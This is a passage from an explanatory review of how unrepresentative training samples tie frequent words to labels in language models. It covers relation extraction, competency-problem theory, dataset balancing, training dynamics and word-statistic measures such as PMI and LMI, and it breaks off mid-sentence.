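# Selection bias and word frequency: how language models tie common words to labels, and how swapped-word test sets measure it

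## How an unrepresentative sample turns a common word into a cue

Selection bias is a mismatch between the data a model learns from and the data people intend it for, caused by how someone chose the examples. In language processing, it often involves single words. Suppose most of the training sentences with a certain label share one common word. A model can then score well by relying on that word and ignoring the rest of the sentence, but it will do badly when a writer makes the same point in rarer words. The link between the word and the label is a spurious correlation because it helps the model on the training data but isn't what the model is supposed to learn.

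Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). The usual way of testing them tends to hide how much they rely on such shortcuts.

### Selection bias in statistics

The idea is much older than language models. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, Heckman (1977) illustrated it with women's wages. Economists can observe wages only for women who work, and having children affects whether a woman takes a job. In a sample of working women, children may therefore seem to affect wages even if they have no effect on what employers pay. A variable that affects who gets into the sample looks like a cause of the outcome. People may select themselves, into jobs or unions for example, or the analyst may select them, say by keeping only families that stayed together throughout a survey.

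Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, carried this over to classifiers, programs that assign a label *y* to an input *x*. She added a variable *s*, which is 1 if an example gets into the sample and 0 if it doesn't. Everything then turns on what *s* depends on:

- If *s* depends on neither *x* nor *y*, the sample is unbiased.
- If *s* depends only on the label, the sample has the wrong proportions of each label, and known methods can correct that.
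- If *s* depends only on the input, so that P(*s* | *x*, *y*) = P(*s* | *x*), some inputs are over-represented, but each input keeps its correct label probabilities.
- If *s* depends on both, the sample alone can't teach the right mapping from inputs to labels.

Selection on the input alone sounds harmless, and for some learning methods it is, given enough data. But the guarantee covers the whole input. It doesn't cover one feature taken by itself, such as whether a sentence contains a particular word. Zadrozny tested this on a standard dataset by making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample. Naive Bayes, a method that treats each feature as separate evidence, made more errors as the biased sample grew. (Decision trees, which split the data on one feature at a time, held up better than she expected.)

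Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, gave selection bias a place in a wider scheme, alongside faulty labels, skewed word representations and learning procedures that exaggerate small differences. Their condition for selection bias is

Q(A_s) ≁ P(A_t)

which means that some attribute A has a different distribution in the source data *s* than in the target data *t*. They had attributes of people in mind. Their best-known case is the "Wall Street Journal effect": tools for grammatical analysis work best on the language of middle-aged white men, because such men wrote most of the newspaper articles that developers traditionally train them on.

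Two of their points about who wrote the text also apply to which words are in it. A model can have selection bias for one use and none for another, because selection bias is defined relative to a target. And nobody can know in advance which attribute will matter.

### Relation extraction and the word "airport"

Relation extraction is the task of naming how two things in a sentence are related. Given "Obama was born in Honolulu", with the person and the city marked, the right answer is "place of birth". Another relation, "place served by transport hub", links an airport or a station to the town it serves. In *On Robustness and Bias Analysis of BERT-based Relation Extraction*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) worried that a model could memorise the link between this relation and the frequent token "airport", and neglect rarer wordings such as "train station". *ReaORE* (2026), a method built on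 large reasoning models, still includes this relation among its candidates.

A model picks up such a link during fine-tuning, when developers take a language model pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled text and train it further on labelled examples of one task. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Google's BERT model. They put marker tokens around the two entities in each sentence and ran the sentence through BERT. They then fed BERT's output for a special opening token, which serves as a summary of the sentence, to a small network that scores every relation. Training adjusts the model to lower its cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct relation less probability. This penalty is the same whether the model got its answer from the whole sentence or from one word.

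The link can be strong in real data. One of the two datasets in the study, Wiki80, has 700 sentences for each of 80 relations. It derives from an earlier collection called FewRel, according to *OpenNRE* (2019), and its sentences come from Wikipedia and the fact database Wikidata. In two runs of FewRel sentences with the transport-hub label on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, the word "airport" appears in 88 of 95 and 40 of 48. Together that is 128 of 143, or about 90%. All but one of the remaining 15 are also about flying, and mention airfields, air bases or airport codes such as TJQ. Only one of the 143 has a railway station as its hub, although the relation's definition mentions train stations.

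Whether this is selection bias depends on the text the model is meant to handle. A sample in which nine in ten airports are hubs could be about right for extracting facts from aviation news, or even have too few hubs, but it's probably far off for local newspapers. *A systematic review of relation extraction task since the emergence of Transformers* (2025) traced 33% of relation-extraction datasets to the same source, Wikipedia.

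### What the classifier gains, and why the test doesn't show it

In a hypothetical training set of 10,000 sentences, each of 20 relations has 500 sentences. The word "airport" appears in 450 of the 500 transport-hub sentences and in 50 sentences about other relations. A rule that uses only this word would answer "transport hub" whenever "airport" appears.

| | Training set | Original test set | Intended text |
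|---|---|---|---|
| Hub label, "airport" present | 450 | 45 | 15 |
| Hub label, "airport" absent | 50 | 5 | 35 |
| Other label, "airport" present | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Other label, "airport" absent | 9,450 | 945 | 945 |
| Accuracy of the one-word rule | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| Share of hub sentences it finds | 90% | 90% | 30% |

A model that uses only the fact that 5% of sentences have the hub label can reach an average training loss of about 0.20 at best on the question "hub or not?" (using natural logarithms). If it also uses whether "airport" is present, it can reach about 0.05, a reduction of roughly three quarters. The model could learn something better only from the 100 sentences out of 10,000 on which the rule fails, and the 50 hub sentences among them are split between stations, ports, airfields and other hubs.

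The rule also exaggerates the pattern in the training data, where 90% of the sentences with "airport" have the hub label, by giving that label to all of them. Shah and colleagues call this overamplification. In one of their examples, women appear in 58% of a dataset's captions about people in kitchens, and standard models trained on the dataset predict women 63% of the time.

The original test set does not reveal this problem. Researchers usually shuffle their labelled examples and hold some back to test the finished model. The held-back sentences mention airports disproportionately often, just as the training sentences do, so the rule scores 99% again.

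In the right-hand column, most hubs are something other than airports, and the rule now misses 35 of the 50 hub sentences. Its overall accuracy is still 96%, but always answering "not a hub" would score 95%. "Airport" is still good evidence in this text, since 15 of the 20 sentences that contain it have the hub label. However, sentences without the word are more likely to have the hub label than they were in the training set. The rate is one in 28 in the intended text, compared with one in 190 in the training set.

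Zadrozny showed more generally that selection bias always affects evaluation, even though some learning methods are immune to it, because a test score is an average over all inputs and a biased sample contains them in the wrong proportions. She demonstrated this with records of charity donors, whose true average gift was 15.62. When she gave richer donors a 90% chance of entering the sample and poorer donors a 30% chance, the sample average was consistently too high. Weighting each record by the inverse of its chance of selection brought the estimate back to 15.62. This correction requires knowing the selection probabilities or estimating them well, and every kind of input must have had some chance of being selected. People who collect sentences from an encyclopedia rarely know how likely a given wording was to be selected.

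### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The high frequency of "airport", to which Li and colleagues attribute the problem, is only part of the cause, and "frequency" can refer to two different things.

A word's *training-set frequency* is how often it occurs in the task's labelled data, and its *general frequency* is how often it occurs in ordinary text. Researchers often give general frequency on the Zipf scale, where a word one point higher is ten times as common. The *word-label correlation* is the gap between a label's share of the examples containing the word and its share of the whole dataset. For "airport" in the invented training set, those shares are 90% and 5%, a gap of 85 percentage points.

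Any of these can be high while another is low. Here are five words as they might look in the same invented training set:

| Word | Training sentences containing it | General frequency | Share of those with the hub label (5% overall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| city | 2,000 | high | 5% |
| airport | 500 | fairly high | 90% |
| constellation | 400 | low | 0% |
| tomorrow | 20 | high | 5% |
| aerodrome | 4 | low | 100% |

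To lower the loss by much, a word must correlate with some label and occur often enough for the correlation to matter. "City" is four times as frequent as "airport" but doesn't help identify a transport hub. "Aerodrome" has a stronger correlation than "airport", but learning it would improve a model's predictions on only four sentences, and a pattern that holds in four out of four sentences could be chance. "Constellation" is common here only because one of the 20 relations is about stars, while "tomorrow" is common in everyday language but rare in an encyclopedia.

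A word's general frequency also matters, because a pretrained model has had less training on rare words and may handle them worse. So if a model fails when someone replaces "airport" with "aerodrome", there are at least two possible reasons. It may have been relying on "airport", or it may handle "aerodrome" poorly. Only the first reason involves selection bias in the labelled data.

### Lost cues and misleading cues

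A model that relies on "airport" can go wrong in two ways, and they call for different tests.

In a *lost cue* failure, the text uses a rarer wording instead of the common word. One FewRel sentence describes the site of a former facility in West Melbourne, near North Melbourne station. The transport-hub label is correct because the station serves West Melbourne, but a model that relies on the word "airport" has no cue for it.

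In a *misleading cue* failure, the word is present but the true label differs from the one associated with it. Another FewRel sentence describes SALSA d'Haïti as an airline with its headquarters at Toussaint Louverture International Airport in Port-au-Prince. The correct label is "place served by transport hub" for the airport and the city, but "headquarters location" for the airline and the city. Both pairs come from the same sentence, so the presence of "airport" can't determine the label.

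The original test set contains only a few cases of each kind (five of each per 1,000 in the invented numbers). A word swap exposes lost cues. If a rarer word replaces "airport" in the 45 test sentences where it goes with the hub label, and the label stays the same, the one-word rule drops from 45 right to none. The swap can't expose misleading cues, because it removes the cue.

To detect a misleading cue, a test has to keep the word and change the label. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe such test sets in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, including film reviews that annotators edited just enough to reverse the verdict. Most of the original wording stays, so words that went with the old label now appear with the new one. The survey also covers a well-known case from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails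 another (the hypothesis). Annotators often wrote contradictory hypotheses by negating the premise, and models learned to link "no" and "never" with contradiction. An entailed hypothesis containing "never" would test whether the word misleads a model, and a contradiction without any negation would test whether the model can manage without the cue.

Passing one kind of test is weak evidence that a model will pass the other. A model that has learned "station" and "aerodrome" as extra cues will pass the swapped-word test but still mislabel the Haitian airline. A model that relies on "airport" appearing with a verb like "serves" may label the airline correctly but miss the railway station.

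Researchers have studied how much this matters in several ways. Some use theory to model how biased sampling makes words correlate with labels. Others count words in existing datasets or test models on unaltered text. Others alter the text, as Li, Chen and colleagues did when they swapped frequent tokens for infrequent ones. Still others change the training, for example by hiding frequent words from the model, to see whether it then performs better without them.

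## What theory says about biased sampling and word frequency

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest theory of how biased sampling ties single words to labels. It starts with an ideal dataset in which no single word predicts the label, then works out how the link between words and labels changes when a person with a slight preference chooses the examples.

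### The competency assumption

In the ideal dataset, a text that contains a given word is equally likely to have each label. If x_i = 1 means that word *i* is in the text, and there are two possible labels, then

p(y | x_i) = 0.5

for every word. (With three labels it would be one third.) Gardner and colleagues call a task with this property a *competency problem*. No word is any use alone, so a model has to work out how words combine.

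In real text, single words can correlate with labels. Film reviews containing "amazing" are mostly positive, for example. But anyone who knows English can also understand "amazing" in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. On this view, the correlation is a fact about how reviewers use "amazing", and a model can learn it without learning how people express opinions. Gardner and colleagues grant that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants accurate labels for film reviews. But they want it removed from tests of whether a machine understands language, and they conclude that in such tasks *all* correlations between single words and labels are spurious.

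That claim is much stronger than saying that a word such as "airport" can mislead a model. Most of the objections are to this stronger claim, and they do not undermine the mathematics that follows.

### How a slight preference creates a correlation

Gardner and colleagues model bias as rejection sampling. A person draws a text from the ideal dataset. If the text contains a given word and has label 0, the person discards it with probability *r* and draws another; otherwise, they keep it. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody builds datasets quite like this, but the result resembles what happens when, for example, instructions nudge crowdworkers towards certain phrases.

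Suppose the person comes across 1,000 reviews containing "amazing", 500 positive and 500 negative, and *r* is 0.5. All the positive reviews stay, but only about 250 of the negative ones do. The positive share is now 500 out of 750, or two thirds. In general,

p(y | x) = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r)

which rises from 0.5 with no rejection to 1 when the person rejects every negative review containing the word. Selection here depends on both the input and the label, the worst of the cases that Zadrozny distinguished.

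The number of examples doesn't appear in this formula, and that is why collecting more data from the same source doesn't help. What shrinks with more data is the random variation around 1/(2 − r). If *n* texts contain the word, the variance of the observed share is

(1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n)

by the usual binomial formula. (The paper prints the whole fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)² squared, which appears to be one square too many. Nothing else depends on it.) With *r* = 0.5, the share is typically within about 9 percentage points of two thirds at 30 occurrences, and within about 0.9 points at 3,000. The bigger dataset gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

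More annotators can reduce the bias, but only if their habits differ. If one person tends to use "amazing" in positive reviews and another tends to use it in negative ones, the two habits may cancel out. Adding annotators doesn't remove habits they all share because of common instructions or common usage.

### Detecting a correlation, and what frequency has to do with it

To decide whether a word's label share differs from what chance would produce, Gardner and colleagues use a standard z-statistic:

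z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, p₀ is the share expected without bias, and *n* is the number of occurrences. For the word with *r* = 0.5, p̂ should be about 2/3 and p₀ is 1/2, so z is about √n/3, which is about 1.8 at 30 occurrences and 18 at 3,000.

A score of 1.8 might look like decent evidence for one word. But about 3% of perfectly unbiased words would score that high by luck, which in a vocabulary of 28,000 words means more than 900 false alarms. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, dividing their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words. This raises the bar to a z of about 4.96. For a two-label task, the formulas then give these figures:

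| Rejection probability *r* | Expected label share | Occurrences needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | about 8,900 |
| 0.25 | 57% | about 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 67% | about 220 |
| 0.9 | 91% | about 37 |

So a word's frequency affects how easily a correlation can be detected, not how strong it is. The same preference produces the same expected share for a rare word as for a common one, but a list of statistically significant words will contain the common word and may well miss the rare one. Ranking words by z therefore doesn't rank them by strength. A word with a 53% share over 10,000 occurrences scores 6 and passes the test, while a word with an 85% share over 40 occurrences scores 4.4 and fails.

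Setting p₀ to an equal split between labels makes no sense for a dataset in which 5% of sentences are about transport hubs. *CKBP v2* (2023), which describes a test set for adding commonsense facts to a knowledge base, instead used each label's share of the whole dataset. It ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times and flagged 83 of 3,852 words.

A cut-off like that is needed because the z-statistic relies on an approximation that fails for small counts. In the invented training set, "aerodrome" appears four times, always with the hub label. The formula gives a very high z of 8.7, but the exact chance of four hub labels in a row is about 6 in a million, which is not low enough to be significant after a correction for 28,000 words.

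### What the test found in SNLI

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset of sentence pairs labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. They set p₀ to one third and found a very large number of words above the line.

Earlier studies had mostly ranked words by pointwise mutual information. In a dataset with equal numbers of each label, this is the same as ranking words by how often they appear with a given label as a share of all their occurrences, and it needs an arbitrary cut-off to exclude words that occur only once. It finds extreme cases such as "nobody", which appears with the contradiction label 99% of the time according to *No More Distractions* (2024), a later analysis of the same data. The z-statistic also finds very frequent words that are only slightly more common with one label. "For" and "to" have the highest scores for the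 neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment.

Gardner and colleagues tested whether such slight associations between words and labels affect models. They gave single words to a version of ALBERT, a pretrained language model, that had been fine-tuned on SNLI. Each word appeared once as the premise, with an empty hypothesis, and once as the hypothesis, with an empty premise. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-scoring words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa, a similar model, the gap for entailment was only 2.2 points on RTE, a dataset with about a hundredth as much training data as SNLI.

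The gaps are good evidence that the model learned something about individual words. But a one-word premise with no hypothesis isn't a natural input, and Gardner and colleagues warn that the model may treat the same words differently in a real sentence. The experiment also can't show whether a strong correlation or a high count influenced the model, since either can produce a high z-score.

They also looked at a subset of SNLI that earlier researchers had selected because its examples were ambiguous to a model during training. Training on such examples had improved generalisation. The subset had far fewer flagged words than a random sample of the same size. The sizes had to match because a smaller sample yields fewer flagged words whatever its quality. The result fits the idea that single-word correlations harm generalisation, though the selection also changed much else about the data.

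### Can editing remove the correlation?

One popular remedy is to take existing examples, change a few words, and label the results afresh. Proposition 1 in *Competency Problems* gives the conditions under which the edited examples are free of single-word correlations. It uses two quantities besides *r*, both defined over the edited texts that contain a given word:

- *s*, the edit sensitivity, is the probability that the edit changed the label.
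- *e* is the probability that the edit put the word there.

The label share for the word among the edited texts is then

(1 − r(s − es + e/2)) / (2 − r)

and setting this equal to one half leads to

r(1 − e)(1 − 2s) = 0

So the edits succeed in only three cases: the original data had no bias (r = 0), the editor newly inserted every word in the edited text (e = 1), or the edits change the label exactly half the time (s = 1/2). The first case leaves nothing to fix and the second is infeasible for natural sentences, so the only practical option is to change the label in exactly half of the edits.

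It may seem odd that changing the label every time doesn't work. Take the word with a two-thirds positive share, and suppose the editor always leaves it in place. If no edit changes the label, the share stays at two thirds. If every edit does, it becomes one third, so the correlation is as strong as before but points the other way. Only a mixture brings it to one half. (Training on the originals and the reversed edits together would also balance the word, but the proposition is about the edited examples alone.)

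Two existing sets of edits fit this pattern. In BoolQ, where the task is to answer yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, the median sensitivity was 0.43, and almost no words in the edited questions were correlated with the label. In IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many words correlated with the label as the originals.

However, the proof relies on the strong assumptions that words occur independently of one another and that whether an edit touches a word is independent of whether it changes the label. Real editing often breaks the second assumption. For example, turning positive reviews negative by adding "terrible" correlates that word with the negative label, even if the original data were balanced. Gardner and colleagues say that no human editing process could realistically meet these conditions. They treat the result as a guideline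 for changing the label about half the time and continuing to check the word statistics.

### Is every correlation between a word and a label spurious?

A case from grammar doesn't fit the assumption well. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" goes with the verb, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" goes with the noun. Gardner and colleagues tested which verb-preposition pairs predict the right attachment. Some pairs, such as "have" and "of", predict it almost perfectly. Gardner and colleagues decided not to count these as flaws in the data because English grammar almost determines the attachment. The exception is sensible, but it depends on their knowledge of English, because the pair would have counted as a flaw on the statistics alone.

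Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, develops a general argument from this kind of difficulty. He separates the question of whether a word correlates with the label from the question of whether changing the word would change the label.

His toy sentences have the form "the pizza / was / delicious", and the task is to judge the sentiment. If reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, then "pizza" predicts a positive label. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence doesn't change its sentiment. This is the classic spurious correlation, and a model that relies on it will fail wherever people prefer sushi.

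Adjectives, by contrast, can predict the label even when no annotator is biased, because negation is less common than plain statement. Suppose people express themselves directly 90% of the time ("was delicious", "was disappointing") and use a negation the other 10% ("wasn't disappointing", "wasn't delicious"). With equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, a sentence with "delicious" will be positive 90% of the time. For both the verb phrase and the adjective to be uninformative, people would have to say "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious", and "wasn't delicious" as often as "was disappointing". Each new grammatical construction adds more such conditions, so Eisenstein expects real language to meet them only in vanishingly rare cases. Even if it did, changing "delicious" to "disappointing" would still reverse the sentiment, so a word can affect the label without being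 correlated with it.

The z-test can still be used to find candidates. In Eisenstein's account, a correlation is necessary for a spurious cue in the causal sense but isn't enough, so someone who knows the task has to decide which of the flagged words shouldn't matter. He acknowledges a gap in his own criterion, which gives no reason to worry about negation words in particular. It treats "wasn't" and "delicious" alike because changing either reverses the sentiment.

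Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a related distinction between irrelevant and necessary words. The director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is irrelevant to the sentiment. The "not" in "The differential will not grow" is necessary, because without it nobody could tell whether the sentence contradicts the premise. They measure necessity by the probability that the label would change if a random word that fits the context replaced the original. A good model should use "not", and doing so causes errors only when the model doesn't also use the surrounding words.

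By this measure, "airport" is closer to "not" than to "Spielberg". If a random noun such as "museum" replaces "airport", the sentence will probably no longer describe a transport hub, but a near-synonym such as "aerodrome" should not change the label. Word-swap tests use near-synonyms, so they can reveal a problem even with a word that is a legitimate clue to the label.

Tests for misleading cues are harder to interpret. To keep the word and change the label, a tester has to change something else, and the model may fail on that instead. For example, models tend to label sentence pairs as entailment when they share most of their words. Joshi and colleagues report that on pairs where that label is wrong, RoBERTa-large got 56.2% right in a purpose-built test, but 93.6% in ordinary data selected for high overlap. The purpose-built test also contained constructions that were rare in training,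 such as certain passives.

### Would a fully balanced dataset be any good?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept the concern about single words and examine its consequences. Their first example is a training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the set meets the competency assumption. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

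Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words, then triples, and so on. But balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text leaves nothing to learn. In a small enough dataset, balancing pairs already has this effect, because each of the four phrases above would need to appear with both labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing removes the harmful correlations and keeps the useful ones.

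Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that full balance is desirable. People fill in what a text leaves out with what is usually true, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on data in which gifts please people only half the time would lose that default. The danger is that models apply defaults when their predictions should be uncertain. A RoBERTa model trained on film reviews was 99.99% confident that "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" was positive, perhaps because of the words "great" and "surprise". Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather have models that can decline to answer, and training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor.

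This argument is strong against perfectly balanced training data but much weaker against balanced tests, where a word-label correlation lets a model score well for the wrong reason. The competency assumption is also most convincing for tests. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, where they don't want a model to have a default.

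### Why training favours frequent and simple cues

None of this explains why a model would rely on the word "airport" when a better rule also fits the data. Work from 2025 and 2026 on how networks learn partly explains it, though mostly for networks far simpler than a modern language model.

A word's frequency affects how fast a model learns it. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyses a model that predicts the next word from the current word only. With plain gradient descent, each step reduces the error for a word by a fraction proportional to the word's frequency, so a word that is 100 times rarer needs roughly 100 times as many steps. The size of this disadvantage depends on the training algorithm. Language models usually train with Adam, which adjusts the size of each weight's updates. A simplified stand-in for Adam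 needed far fewer steps than gradient descent when the vocabulary was large.

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models, though without some of the usual layers. Early in training, the weight linking one word to a possible next word is approximately proportional to

(frequency of the first word) × (share of the next word after it − share if all words were equally likely)

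This is close to the product of training-set frequency and word-label correlation. In the invented training set, "airport" appears in 500 sentences and has a gap of 85 percentage points, while "aerodrome" appears in four and has a gap of 95 points. If the same expression held for relation labels, the link for "airport" would start more than 100 times as strong as the link for "aerodrome". "City", with 2,000 sentences and no gap, would have no link. So frequency can make the model learn a correlation sooner, even though it doesn't make the correlation stronger in the data.

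Measurements are consistent with the theory. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked when models learned each token and found that they learned rare tokens substantially later. In small experiments with tasks of unequal frequency, *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) found that narrow networks learned only the most frequent tasks, and that only wider networks learned the rarer ones.

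A feature's simplicity also has a separate effect. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a task where the label depends on whether two yes-or-no features differ. Neither feature alone predicts the label, so the task is a small competency problem. They then added a third feature that agrees with the label in most examples, like a word with a biased label share, and trained a small two-layer network.

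The network learns the biased feature first, and exponentially fast. It also starts to learn the true rule, but the initial updates toward it are much smaller because the rule requires weights on two features to line up. Soon the network can use the biased feature to classify most examples correctly and with high confidence. Those examples then contribute very little to further updates, and progress on the true rule nearly stops. In the limit of many features, the network gets almost everything right when the biased feature agrees with the label and almost everything wrong when it doesn't. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule without the biased feature.

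The proof covers only extreme bias, where the share of counterexamples shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. In simulations with a larger, fixed share, the network eventually learns the true rule but keeps the biased feature in a separate group of neurons.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on what happens during training, suggests that the apparent preference for simple patterns might really be a preference for frequent ones, if simple patterns just happen to be more common. That can't be the whole story in LaBonte and Muthukumar's task, where the true rule holds in every example and the simple cue in fewer. Nor can simplicity explain Kunstner and Bach's result, since their words differ in frequency and are otherwise equally easy to learn. Both effects seem real. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset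 De-Biasing*, put them into one condition for a simplified network. The spurious cue comes first if

(strength of the cue) × (2α − 1) > (strength of the real feature)

where α is the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label. If that share is 90%, the cue wins the early race unless the real feature is at least 80% as strong. At 60%, the real feature needs to be only 20% as strong.

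Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that training doesn't always even out an early lead. In linear networks, features shared by a larger group of examples also had more influence on the finished model, provided the examples within each group varied. Their experiments on images with more complex networks gave similar results.

More training data can still help in one respect, despite what the rejection model implies. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to correct its errors, and only the second part grows with the number of examples. Suppose the full rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the one-word rule but saves 0.05 bits per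 example. It then gives the shorter total beyond 100,000 examples. The word's label share stays the same throughout, as Gardner and colleagues say, but the exceptions accumulate until the full rule saves more bits than it adds. If the sample contains no exceptions, the full rule saves nothing, and no amount of data from that source will make the model stop relying on the word. Marty and colleagues also found that large amounts of data carry a risk, because a model can then learn complicated cues that are specific to its sources and may fail elsewhere.

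## What word counts and model behaviour show on unaltered text

If the theory is right, models should rely most on words that are both frequent in the training data and correlated with a label. Researchers can check this on unaltered text by counting words, observing how a model responds to them, and comparing its scores between test items where a cue helps and items where it misleads. The early studies did this for single words. Since 2023, studies of large language models have looked at which of two statements has the more common wording, a cue that researchers can't detect by counting single words.

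### Three scores for one word

LCQMC is a dataset of Chinese question pairs, and the task is to decide whether the two questions in each pair mean the same thing. The word 简便 ("handy") appears in 35 of its 238,766 training pairs, and 33 of those are matches, compared with 58% of all training pairs.

The simplest score for a word is the share of examples containing it that have a given label. Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) call this the *biased degree* in *Less Learn Shortcut*. The biased degree of "handy" is 33/35, or 0.94.

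Pointwise mutual information (PMI) also takes account of how common the label is overall:

PMI(w, l) = log( p(w, l) / (p(w) p(l)) ) = log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

For "handy" this is ln(0.943/0.580), or about 0.49. A word with no correlation scores zero.

Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by the share of the data in which the word and the label occur together:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

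For "handy", p(w, l) is 33 out of 238,766, so LMI is about 67 millionths. Compare 漂浮 ("float"), which appears in only five pairs, none of them a match:

| | "handy" | "float" |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with its main label | 33 of 35 (match) | 5 of 5 (no match) |
| Biased degree | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| PMI | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| LMI (millionths) | 67 | 18 |

Biased degree and PMI both rank "float" above "handy", though "float" appears in only five examples. LMI ranks "handy" higher because it appears in more examples. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, chose LMI for this reason when they studied FEVER, a dataset of claims that a model must check against evidence. (They divide by the number of phrase occurrences instead of the number of examples, which shrinks all the values but hardly affects the ranking.) The phrase "did not" topped their list for refuted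 claims, with a refuted share of 83%. But LMI can give too much weight to frequency, and it ranked "to be", with a refuted share of only 50%, above "unable to", with 88%.

Another way to deal with rare words is to smooth the counts. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) added 100 to every word-label count before computing PMI. That would change "handy" from 33 out of 35 to 133 out of 235, or 57%, and the word would look unbiased. The z-statistic is nearly as strict. "Handy" scores 4.3, below the threshold of about 5.1 that a Bonferroni correction for all the words in LCQMC would set.

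### How many words are biased

Du and colleagues use a much looser definition, counting a word as biased if it occurs in at least three training examples and at least 80% of those examples have the same label. By that definition, 15,866 of the 58,230 words (27%) in the LCQMC training set are biased, and 41% of the training pairs contain at least one.

Chance could account for a good part of the list, since most words in any large vocabulary are rare. If labels were random, a word that occurs in three pairs would have the same label in all three 27% of the time. A word that occurs in five pairs needs at least four with the same label to make the list, which would happen 41% of the time.

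Chance can't explain all of the ties between words and labels, though. Most pairs are matches, so chance should tie more words to "match" than to "no match". Du and colleagues found the reverse, with 4,721 words tied to "match" and 11,145 to "no match". One plausible reason is that two questions usually differ in meaning when a rare word appears in only one of them. If so, many of these biased words are legitimate clues to the label.

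The share of training examples that contain a biased word varies widely between datasets. It is 95% in Chnsenticorp, a set of 9,600 Chinese reviews, 4.8% in SNLI, and 0.25% in MNLI, another large inference dataset. The comparison is rough because Du and colleagues specify their thresholds only for question matching. Low shares are also to be expected in SNLI and MNLI because crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label, so every word in a premise appears with all three labels.

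The words in the hypotheses, however, do correlate with the labels. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the SNLI hypotheses without their premises, and it got 67% of the labels right. Always choosing the most common label would have got 34% right.

Datasets written by language models can be more biased than those written by people. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral nearly the same instructions that the SNLI crowdworkers had received. They then looked for words that appeared with one label at least 80% of the time. In GPT-4's hypotheses, "swimming" occurred 16,281 times, 92% of them with the contradiction label. Apparently GPT-4 often contradicted a picture caption by placing the people in a swimming pool. In an equally large sample of SNLI, the most frequent word that met the 80% threshold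 for contradiction was "sleeping", which occurred 1,747 times. A BERT model given only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the machine-written datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI.

### How models respond to biased words

These counts don't show that a model uses the words. Du and colleagues looked for signs that BERT, ERNIE and RoBERTa, three pretrained models that are very small by today's standards, do use them.

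Du and colleagues first measured the training loss as they fine-tuned each model on LCQMC with the training pairs in different orders. When the pairs with biased words came first, the loss fell faster than with shuffled data, then rose slightly once the other pairs began. When the biased pairs came last, the loss fell slowly until the model reached them, then dropped faster. So the biased pairs are easier to learn. This is partly true by construction, because Du and colleagues picked the words for their labels in this same training set, and a model can memorise even a word that appears with the same label five times out of five by chance.

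Next they measured how much each word contributed to a prediction, using LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. Biased words ranked among the top four contributors about 80% of the time in the LCQMC test set. The figure was similar in DuQM, a set of deliberately tricky pairs based on search queries, and 68% in OPPO, which comes from a voice assistant. The pairs average 9 to 11 words, so a word picked at random would rank in the top four around 40% of the time. Biased words also ranked there clearly more often than random words chosen after excluding very common function words.

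That is decent evidence of influence, but word-contribution methods have their own biases. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested several on artificial data and found that they favoured different words and different positions in the sentence. A large contribution also isn't necessarily bad, since an unusual word in a question may be what a careful reader would notice.

Finally, Du and colleagues asked whether biased words push a model towards "their" label. For each label they computed

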